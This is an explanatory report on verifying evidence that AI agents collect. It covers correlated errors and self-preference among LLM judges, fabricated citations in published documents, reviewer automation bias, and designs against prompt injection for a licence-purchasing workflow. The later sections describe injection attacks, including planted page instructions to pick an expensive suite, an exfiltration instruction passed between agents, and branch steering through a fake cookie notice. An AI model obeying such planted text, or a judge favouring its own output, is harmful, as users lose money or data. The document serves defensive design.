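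Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between models' errors on a task similar to checking a citation. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent votes for a panel of n judges: n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For nine judges it gives 2.2, and at this correlation adding judges could never raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Unanimity was still informative, since accuracy was only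 63.1% on the pairs where at least one judge dissented.

Part of the 9.1% may reflect debatable labels. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and deliberately included many pairs on which they disagreed. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

Newer models don't appear to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing the better answer is a different task from checking a claim against a page, so 0.56 is only a rough guide to the correlation an office would see.

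Choosing models from different companies does little to reduce the correlation between them. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, but the small models are less accurate. A mixed panel of 11 models was right in 91.5% of cases by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

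### Voting and debate

More elaborate voting doesn't recover the lost information. Kohli weighted each judge by its measured accuracy and gained only 0.2 percentage points over a simple majority. Of the methods that gave stable results, the best closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent judges. On three of four datasets, the best single model beat every method, though this comparison slightly favours the single model because identifying the best one requires a labelled sample.

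Hossain and colleagues designed two voting rules that account for errors judges share. The first gives less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes. The second discounts a group of judges with a known weakness, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. The second rule raised precision by 2 to 5 points when the team planted errors of that kind. On eight sets of factual claims checked against documents, neither rule beat a simple majority vote.

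Asking one model several times is an even weaker check. Taking the majority vote of repeated answers from a single lenient judge barely reduced its false acceptances, as described in the section on screenshots.

In a debate, the checkers read one another's arguments before giving a final verdict. This can help if one has found a footnote the others missed. But their final verdicts are no longer separate evidence, because a confident mistake by one checker can persuade the rest. An office that uses debate should record each checker's verdict before the exchange, and count a changed verdict only if the checker cites a passage that another program or person can look up. Longer reasoning doesn't by itself make models more independent. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

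### Do models favour their own work?

A model that validates evidence it collected itself may also favour its own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even when judges worked from a list of specific requirements. The effect was stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. It persisted when the comparison was limited to text that was equally predictable to the judge, so familiar wording doesn't fully explain it.

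Some apparent favouritism is ordinary error, because a model that gets a question wrong will often judge the same wrong answer to be right, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested earlier findings against a baseline that allowed for this. Only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant, but they accounted for about 90% of the total measured self-preference, so the correction mainly removed weak cases. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a shared mistake as correct.

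Telling a model who produced a piece of work can also bias its judgement. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story requirements. Models had picked each set from a common list, so the judges couldn't identify who had chosen it by writing style. The judges didn't favour their own selections when the sets were unlabelled, but they gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false. A workflow can avoid this bias simply by removing the collector's name before the validator sees the claim.

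### More votes or better evidence?

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) compared the value of a second model with that of a second source. They took true statements based on Wikipedia and made false versions by changing a number or a name. Three small models then judged the statements, first from memory and then with a reference passage. The table shows how many false and true statements each method accepted.

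| Method | Altered numbers: false accepted | Altered numbers: true accepted | Altered names: false accepted | Altered names: true accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, from memory | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| All three agree, from memory | 20.1% | 27.3% | 3.5% | 39.4% |
| Majority, with the passage | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

For numbers, requiring unanimity halved the acceptance of both true and false statements, so a unanimous "true" was no more informative than a majority one. Either verdict multiplied the odds that the statement was true by about 1.4. For names, unanimity raised that factor from 5 to 11. Supplying the passage removed every error for both numbers and names.

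This test was easy because each passage directly contradicted the changed word and the researchers knew it was the right passage. On 190 false scientific claims, the same models unanimously accepted ten from memory and none when they had the relevant abstract. When a basic keyword search chose the evidence instead, the share of false claims accepted by a majority of the models still fell from 21% to about 2%, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from 60% to about 30%, as the models rejected true claims when given the wrong passage.

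A reference can also distract a model. The models wrongly accepted about 1% of self-contradictory statements when judging from memory and 14% when given a passage, perhaps because they checked the statement against the passage and missed the statement's own contradiction.

### Which changes make a check more independent?

| Change | Measured result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | With the right passage, false acceptance of altered numbers fell from 43% to 0% (Zhou and Lin) | Poor retrieval halved the acceptance of true claims |
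| A deterministic test | 92% of the numbers that a strict program passed came from the right source (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) | It passed only 23% of all the numbers |
| A different model | Three leading models voting were right 93.3% of the time, against an average of 92% alone (Hossain and colleagues) | Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 |
| Hiding the author's name | Self-preference disappeared (Chae and colleagues) | The task was to rate story requirements, not citations |
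| Hiding the agent's reasoning | Accuracy fell by 1.8 points (*OSReward*) | The judges still saw the agent's actions |
| A different search engine | No measured gain in accuracy | Both engines may return copies of one press release |

The result on hiding an agent's reasoning comes from judges of whole computer tasks, where the reasoning can explain an unclear action. Sauron's isolated checker has a narrower job and needs only the claim and the passage. The two-step remedy for agreement bias suggests that the order of reading may matter more than hiding the reasoning altogether.

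A different search engine may help the validator avoid the old stored copy that the collector read. The validator should still trace the results to their origin before counting them as a second source.

To check the licence price, the office would gain most from having the validator open the vendor's order form and a program compare the figures. A second model is more useful for wording that needs interpretation, such as the footnote about 20 seats. Even then, the approver should give agreement between two models less weight than two independent judgements, unless the office has measured how often both models make the same mistake on the office's own claims.

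## How well do people check the evidence that agents collect?

Because two models can miss the same errors, many workflows leave the final check to a person. That check only helps if the person looks at the evidence. Several organisations and journals have published documents with false references, even though somebody had approved each document.

### A consulting report with real sources and false claims

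In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies around the world use AI agents. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI writing and false citations, examined the report's 45 citations. It judged that five accurately cited real sources, 28 had a wrong title, author or date but probably corresponded to a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace.

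GPTZero also rated whether the sources it could trace supported the claims. Combining its two sets of ratings gives this table.

| Citation details | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Doesn't support it | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Untraceable (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The often repeated figure of five accurate citations out of 45 counts citations with correct details, not citations that support their claims. Eleven citations with wrong details led to a source that backed the claim, while only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully backed it. The citation for the Swiss bank UBS had the correct title and led to a real magazine article, but GPTZero found no description of AI agents in it. A reviewer who only confirmed that the article existed would have accepted the claim.

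GPTZero profits from findings like these, so outside confirmation matters. For *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, the Financial Times asked organisations about some of the claims made about them. UBS called the claim about it "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways called the one about it "not accurate", and Transport for London called the one about it "misleading". These replies are good evidence that the claims were wrong, whether or not AI wrote them.

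Nobody has proved that an AI tool wrote the citations in KPMG's report. GPTZero inferred it from its own AI detector and from the pattern of errors, such as paraphrased titles throughout the list and articles about companies that list those companies as the authors. KPMG took the report off some of its websites and told the Financial Times that it expects staff to check AI content and verify sources. In its statement, KPMG did not confirm that anyone used AI or say who reviewed the report.

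### Invented references in medical journals

The largest count of fabricated references comes from a research letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team's software examined 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026. It compared each reference's title with the database record for the identifier given. If the titles didn't match, the software searched four databases for the reference's title and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it.

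The software checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. About 91% of those papers had only one or two fabricated references. One paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold rise. The "12-fold" increase in most news coverage refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 to 51 by the end of 2025.

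The team estimated that 91% of the 4,046 references the software flagged as fabricated really were, so perhaps 360 are genuine. But Practical Neurology notes that the team didn't measure how many fabrications the software missed, and left out references without a PubMed identifier. The true number of fabricated references could be well above 4,046.

Fabrications rose sharply from mid-2024, about when the first papers written with chatbots would have appeared, but the letter doesn't establish a cause. Topaz and colleagues also list deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as possible explanations. Two statements in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* would fail a check against the letter. The headline states the cause as fact, and the opening says more than 4,000 papers were affected, when that figure counts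 references.

A false reference is weak evidence that AI wrote the rest of a paper. GPTZero found invented citations in papers that had passed review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that about half of those papers seemed to be AI-generated or to have involved heavy AI use.

Topaz told CBS News that an AI app he was using to polish a paper inserted a fake citation, which got past several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it. In one 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references the software could check were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists as authors, so a reviewer would have to look it up to discover that it was fake.

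Journals don't reliably correct papers after publication either. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected, which would mean journals had acted on only about 45.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which the communications department published for comment on 10 April 2026. On 24 April an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft. The next day the news site News24 reported that the draft cited research that didn't exist. At least six of its 67 references were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April.

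In his withdrawal statement, reported in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), the minister called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation" for the draft's fictitious references. A month later the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told Parliament that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document. She traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish as background material. When the committee's chairperson asked whether the fictitious references had come from that document, she didn't confirm it, because the investigation was still under way. The officials have therefore admitted using AI, but its role in the false references was still unproven in May.

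Accounts of what approvers do are rare, but in this case Malatsi told Parliament that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", as ITWeb reports. The department had relied on its staff to disclose any use of AI, and nobody did.

| Document | Who found the false references | Evidence that AI produced them |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG report | GPTZero | Inferred from the pattern of errors and an AI detector |
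| 2,810 biomedical papers | Topaz and colleagues | Inferred from timing, with other causes possible |
| Topaz's own paper | A journal editor | Topaz's own account |
| South African draft policy | News24 | Officials admitted using ChatGPT for editing, but not as the source of the references |

We can't calculate an error rate for human reviewers from these cases, because nobody counts the false references that reviewers remove before publication, and an approver has described the checking for only one of the three documents, the draft policy. Measuring how well people check requires an experiment in which they judge the same evidence under known conditions.

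### Annotators who judged first and then saw the verdict

Rosset and colleagues did something similar with the 106 outside runs they used to test the Universal Verifier, the validator described in the section on screenshots. Annotators first practised on ten runs with known answers. At least two of them then judged each run independently, and they could change their verdicts after seeing the validator's.

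The annotators changed 34 verdicts, or 16.6% of the total, on whether the agent had achieved the user's goal. They changed 33 to match the validator's verdict (31 from success to failure and two to success) and one to differ from it. Cohen's kappa between the annotators and the validator rose from 0.39 to 0.63, although the paper's main results list the later figure as 0.58.

One reading is that the annotators had missed real failures. An annotator quoted in the paper describes four of them:

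- The agent found the names of some Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave them to the user.
- It set all the right filters for a used Porsche, then chose one when a cheaper listing was still on the screen.
- It listed services at a UPS pickup point that sounded normal but appeared in no screenshot.
- It selected weekly cleaning on one site and recommended a cleaner from another, with no confirmation that this cleaner offered a weekly service.

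Anyone with the recording can check such failures, so the annotator didn't have to rely on the validator's judgment. The annotator diagnosed a habit of "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

Alternatively, the annotators may have deferred to the validator. No group saw a deliberately wrong verdict, so the study can't show how often people would have followed one. Some of the validator's objections were probably mistaken, because it often rejects successful runs. Still, the annotators didn't always defer. The published rates imply that when the validator objected to a run an annotator had passed, the annotator changed the verdict to failure about two thirds of the time.

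The annotators disagreed on 22 runs before seeing the verdicts and on 18 afterwards, which Rosset and colleagues describe as a slight improvement. Kappa nevertheless fell slightly, because the annotators now judged many more runs to be failures and so would agree more often by chance. Both had also read the same reasoning, which would bring them closer together whether it was right or wrong, so their agreement doesn't show whether their judgements became more accurate.

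Each reading is probably right about some of the verdicts. To find out how often each is right, researchers could ask experts who hadn't seen the validator's output to judge the 34 changed cases again, or give a new group of annotators some false verdicts mixed in with the true ones. So far, the rise in kappa shows that the validator's reasons are persuasive, and the four examples show that at least some of those reasons are sound.

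### How often do people open the evidence?

Most people who receive an AI answer have less reason to inspect the evidence than the annotators, whose job was to inspect recordings. In *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March of that year. When a results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits.

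Many of those searches were surely casual, and someone about to spend an office's money might click more often. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that people check a citation just because it has a link.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission to do things like run a command or edit a file. That doesn't show that they approved carelessly, because if 95% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved 95%. An office needs to know what share of harmful requests people approve, which the overall approval rate doesn't measure.

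### When a citation makes people less careful

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Citations can increase this bias because they look like proof that someone has already checked. In a randomised experiment, Li and Aral (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025) found that reference links raised people's trust in AI search answers even when the links were wrong or invented. The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show how many people would have made a bad purchase.

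In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had people check factual claims using either retrieved passages or a language model's explanations. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the explanations saved time, but people relied on the explanations too much when they were wrong. This is a reason for an office to show reviewers the source's own words before the validator's account of them.

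Rare errors are also easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading claims is a different task, but if the same happens there, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the bad claims as the collector improves and bad claims become rarer.

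### What to put in front of a reviewer

If a reviewer has to approve the claim that a licence costs $49 a month on the annual plan, the screen should show the claim beside the exact passage, including the table's heading and the footnote about 20 seats, so that comparing them takes seconds. The stored copy of the full page should be one click away, since a relevant condition may appear elsewhere on the page. The experiment by Si and colleagues supports showing passages, although it used encyclopedia text rather than captured pages. None of the experiments described here tested whether a link to the full copy improves decisions, and Pew's figure suggests that many reviewers wouldn't open it without a reason.

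The screen should also show evidence against the claim, such as another source that lists $59. Si and colleagues tested a version of this by having the model argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. People relied less on wrong explanations, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who had read the retrieved passages. An argument a model invents for balance is also weaker than a conflicting source, so the validator should show a contrary source if it has found one and otherwise leave that space empty.

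It also matters whether people make their own judgement before or after they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's recommendation, including one in which they decided first and then saw the recommendation. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than adding an explanation did. But participants liked them less, and if an office requires one for every minor claim, its staff may start entering a token first answer. Participants in the Universal Verifier study also decided first, but the study had no comparison group that saw the validator's verdict from the start.

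### Random audits and planted errors

In a random audit, a reviewer opens some sources from every report, including sources for claims that the validator accepted. The rarer the errors are, the more sources the reviewer needs to open to find one. If six of the 67 references in the South African draft were false, a reviewer who looked up five at random would have had a 38% chance of finding at least one false reference. Looking up 20 would have raised that to 89%.

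Fake references are much easier to catch in some documents. A second South African department, Home Affairs, suspended two senior officials over an immigration policy document in which News24 found that 102 of 148 references were fake, as Bettencourt (2026) reports in *Home Affairs Chops Bosses for Fake AI Policy Research*. Looking up three references at random would have exposed at least one fake 97% of the time. Fabrications are much harder to find in the typical case from the *Lancet* audit, where papers averaged about 50 references. Five random lookups in a paper of that length with one fabrication would find it only 10% of the time. A small audit can expose a careless collector, or estimate its error rate over many reports, but it can't show that an individual report is free of fabrications. Software can look up every reference, as Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers do before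 peer review, which leaves reviewers more time to check whether the references support the claims.

The office can test the reviewer, rather than the collector, by planting claims it knows are false in the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 70%, though with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. If the same reviewer found seven real errors in that period, there were probably about ten in all, of which three got through.

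That estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A changed price is easy to plant and fairly easy to spot, while a missing condition is harder to plant and to spot. The validator Sauron, for example, did much better on planted faults than on real errors. An office can make the test more realistic by reusing mistakes that its own collector has made. It must also label the planted claims in a file the reviewer can't see and remove any that the reviewer misses, so that none reach the approver.

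## How can gathering evidence be kept apart from approving actions?

A reviewer who catches 70% of planted errors misses 30%, and automatic validators make mistakes too. The harm a mistake does depends on what the program that made it can do. If the agent that reads the vendor's website also holds the office's payment card, one bad page can lead straight to a purchase. If only a separate approver can release the money, the same page leads to a bad report, and the approver still has a chance to stop the purchase.

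### Two keys for one lock

Saltzer and Schroeder described this idea as separation of privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Banks use the same arrangement for safe-deposit boxes.

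Two more of their principles apply here. Under least privilege, every program gets only the powers its job requires. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually makes the system refuse a legitimate request, which people notice, but a mistake in a rule that forbids access can go unnoticed for years.

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson applied a similar idea, called separation of duty, to business records. One employee authorises a purchase, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment, so a fake purchase requires several people to cooperate.

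The collector, validator and approver can divide the work of a purchase in the same way. But requiring two of them to agree adds no protection if one web page can mislead both.

### Pages that give orders

A language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on as one stream of words and cannot reliably tell them apart. Someone who controls part of a web page can therefore plant instructions for any agent that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hotel description containing an instruction for booking agents to choose the expensive suite even if the user asked for a simple room.

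The attacker doesn't need to own the site, because reviews, advertisements and marketplace listings contain text the site's owner didn't write. A person may not see the planted instructions if the text is tiny or matches the background. Many sites already send automated visitors a different page, and a hostile site can do the same to hide the instructions from anyone who later clicks the link. The capture from the collector's visit may then be the only record of what the agent read.

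A validator that reads this capture also reads the planted text. If the text contains an instruction for models to report the price as confirmed, the collector and the validator may both follow it, and the approver would then receive two reports that agree.

A hostile page can also contain false information, such as a false price. Separating the roles can stop instructions on a page from directing actions, but it doesn't detect false content, so the office still needs the checks on evidence described in the earlier sections.

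For the first problem, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so the designs below all restrict what an agent can do.

### A collector that can't spend money

The simplest restriction is to give the collector a browser with no saved logins, no payment card and no access to the office's files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a test that a developer can apply to any agent. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

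- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work on its own. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

The office's collector reads untrusted pages and sends requests to outside sites, so it shouldn't have private data. It's better not to give it even the office's price limit, because a web request can leak the limit, and a seller who learns that the office will pay up to $50 has no reason to charge $45. The payment program has the card and can place orders, so it shouldn't read web pages freely.

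One drawback of this split is that a collector without a login can't see a discount that the vendor shows only to existing customers. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't prevent ordinary agent mistakes, false information in an answer, or users confirming a warning without reading it.

When several programs work together, instructions planted on a web page can still reach the payment program, even though it never opens the page. The payment program acts on the collector's report, which may contain text copied from the page, so the instructions can get through unless something filters what passes between the two programs.

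### A reader that can only fill in a form

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison proposed a filter of this kind. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller commands to fetch the email, store it under a label such as VAR1, and get a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model handles only the labels, so instructions in the email can't reach it.

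The controller can pass an answer to the privileged model if it can first check the answer's format, such as whether it is one category from a fixed list. For a vendor's pricing page, the quarantined model could return typed fields: a number for the price, a currency code, "month" or "year" for the billing period, and a whole number for the minimum order. The controller rejects anything that doesn't fit these fields, such as an instruction to buy the premium plan.

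The form also excludes useful text. If it has no field for an unusual condition, such as a vendor's discount that ends after three months, that condition is lost. The office can add a field for whether the page has any other conditions, with the answers "yes", "no" and "cannot tell", and send the "yes" and "cannot tell" cases to a person.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats it.

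### Six patterns compared

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues catalogue six designs, including Willison's. Each limits an agent in a different place.

| Pattern | How it works | What remains possible, or what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can't use what it finds to decide what to do next |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted text | A page can change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
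| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer | A document can misrepresent itself, but can't affect how the others are read |
| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only through labels | A page can still falsify the value behind a label |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | A page can still falsify values, and the planner must foresee what the task needs |
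| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | It guards against instructions in the request, not against those in a web page |

Map-reduce suits a collector that compares several suppliers. A separate, isolated model reads each supplier's page and returns a price, and a program picks the lowest. A hostile supplier can still post a false price, but instructions on its page can't make the agent ignore a competitor.

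Fixing the plan first works well when the user's request determines the steps. If someone asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the plan is to read the calendar and email him the schedule. A planted calendar entry can alter the text of the email but can't change who receives it.

The address is safe in this example only because the user supplied it. If the agent has to look it up, an attacker may be able to change it.

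### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The dual-model design keeps instructions in the notes away from the planner. But the quarantined model still has to extract the address, and planted text could make it return an attacker's address. The assistant would then send the document to the attacker, even though its plan hadn't changed.

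Researchers at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. If the assistant extracts an address from an email, the address inherits the email's "untrusted" tag.

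Before each tool call, the interpreter applies rules to these tags. A rule for sending email might require a trusted recipient. If the address is already in the user's contacts, the email goes out; otherwise, the assistant asks the user first. A program makes this decision, so persuasive wording on a page can't influence it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using assistants, with comparable task performance. But somebody has to write and maintain its rules. If they are too strict, the assistant keeps asking for permission, and tired users start agreeing to everything.

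### What later tests found

AgentDojo's tools have clear purposes, such as sending an email or reading a calendar, but a browser agent mostly clicks, and a click can open a tab or confirm a payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. The planner has to prepare for whatever might appear on the screen before seeing it, so its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallback steps that didn't run. On OSWorld, the set of desktop tasks from earlier sections, the adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although some small open models improved by up to 19%.

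CaMeL also protects one agent at a time, while the collector, validator and approver form a chain. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three agents, each running CaMeL, had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One database entry contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents handled the entry as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats anything its caller sends as a user's instruction. The notification agent posted the summary on Slack and emailed it to the attacker.

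Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, so the Slack case supports the claim that the gap exists more than the claim that attackers would often find it by chance. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the reduction was smaller with stronger models. In the office's workflow, the collector's findings should likewise reach the validator as labelled data, never as part of the validator's instructions.

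CaMeL checks its rules call by call while the plan is running. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may do a lot of work before it reaches a forbidden step, and that some rules concern the whole plan, such as requiring approval before an action. Its system converts the plan into a map of possible states and checks every path before the first tool call. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the system sometimes rejects a safe plan.

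One of the CaMeLoT rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text. An office that wants to pay a price listed on a website can't follow that rule in full, but it can still apply the rule to the recipient and let the website affect the amount only within limits that a person has set.

### When a page chooses the branch

Suppose the office's plan is "If the price is $50 or less, renew the contract; otherwise, stop." The page can't add a step, but the price on it determines which step comes next. An attacker who wants the office to renew only has to display a low price. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already has a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

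*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 101 tasks for measuring branch steering. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against a dual-model agent with a fixed plan, so fixing the plan in advance gave little protection.

The COBRA defence attaches permissions to each branch before the agent reads anything. The permissions specify which sites, operations and tools the branch may use, and which values each field may contain. They expire when the agent moves to another branch. COBRA applies them to the request that leaves the computer instead of to the click, because the request contains the actual operation, such as approving a loan. If the task needs a critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA prompts the user for it.

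No attack in the benchmark succeeded against COBRA. On tasks without an attack, it kept 97% of the dual-model agent's performance, and it wrongly blocked something in four of 138 runs without an attack. When the team switched off the protection that each test targeted, 87.6% of the attacks succeeded.

The 0% attack success rate should be read with caution, because the same team built the defence and the benchmark, and an attack counted as successful only if the action broke an active permission. A false price of $45 would not count if the permission allowed anything up to $50. Without an approved description of a site's operations, COBRA can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what it does on them. The permissions limit the damage a false value can do, but the office still needs other evidence to find out whether the value is false.

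### A contract renewal from start to finish

Suppose the office's contract for 25 software licences ends on 30 November. The manager is willing to let an agent renew it for 12 months if the public price is no more than $50 a month per licence. At $49, the renewal costs $14,700 before tax.

Before anyone opens a web page, the manager writes a mandate that records the supplier's account number and web domain, the plan, the number of licences, the contract length, the currency, the $50 limit and the renewal deadline. Neither the collector nor the validator can edit this file.

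The collector finds the pricing page with a browser that has no login. The browsing tool saves the page, and a quarantined reader fills in the evidence record.

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Final address and retrieval time | The supplier's pricing page, 10:05 on 12 November | Browsing tool |
| Stored copy | Full page text, server response and screenshot, with a hash | Browsing tool |
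| Plan | Annual | Reader, from a fixed list |
| Price and currency | 49.00, US dollars | Reader |
| Unit | Per licence, per month, before tax | Reader, from a fixed list |
| Minimum order | 20 | Reader |
| Other conditions | No | Reader: yes, no or cannot tell |
| Passages | Positions of the table row, its heading and the footnote | Reader |

**The validator's tests.** A program runs the first three tests and the last one, and a language model runs the other two:

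1. The address belongs to the domain in the mandate.
2. The tool retrieved the page less than 24 hours ago. An unknown retrieval time fails.
3. The hash matches the stored copy, and the listed passages contain the price and the minimum order.
4. Each field follows from its passage. The model sees only the field and the passage, and must answer "supported", "contradicted" or "cannot tell".
5. The rest of the page contains no condition that changes the price for this office.
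6. A second visit, with a different tool and from a different network, finds the same price.

Planted text could still change the model's answer in the fourth or fifth test, but the model can only return one of three verdicts, so the text can't reach the approver. As in Sauron, one part looks for evidence and a separate part checks it. The sixth test helps detect pages that show different visitors different content, although a site could recognise both visits as automated.

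**The approval rule.** The approver here is a short program. It issues a permission only if all six tests pass, the price is at most $50, the minimum order is at most 25, and the renewal date hasn't passed. Otherwise it issues nothing, which is the fail-safe default. It reads the mandate, the typed fields and the test results, but no text from the web.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe an unforgeable ticket, called a capability, that proves its holder may use a particular object. The office's permission works similarly. It covers one renewal of 25 licences from one supplier account, on the annual plan for 12 months, at $49 per licence per month and $14,700 in total before tax. The approver signs it with a key that neither the collector nor the validator has. The permission expires after 30 minutes, and the payment program can use it only once.

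The price could change between the validator's test and the payment. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly warned about systems that remember the result of an earlier authority check, because the authority may have changed since.

The payment program therefore opens the supplier's order form in the office's account just before paying. It reads the supplier, plan, quantity, contract length and total from fixed places on the form, without using a language model, and compares them with the permission. If anything differs, it cancels the permission and the process starts again. A lower price also counts as a difference, because it may belong to another plan. If the supplier has redesigned the form, the program can't find the fields, so it doesn't pay.

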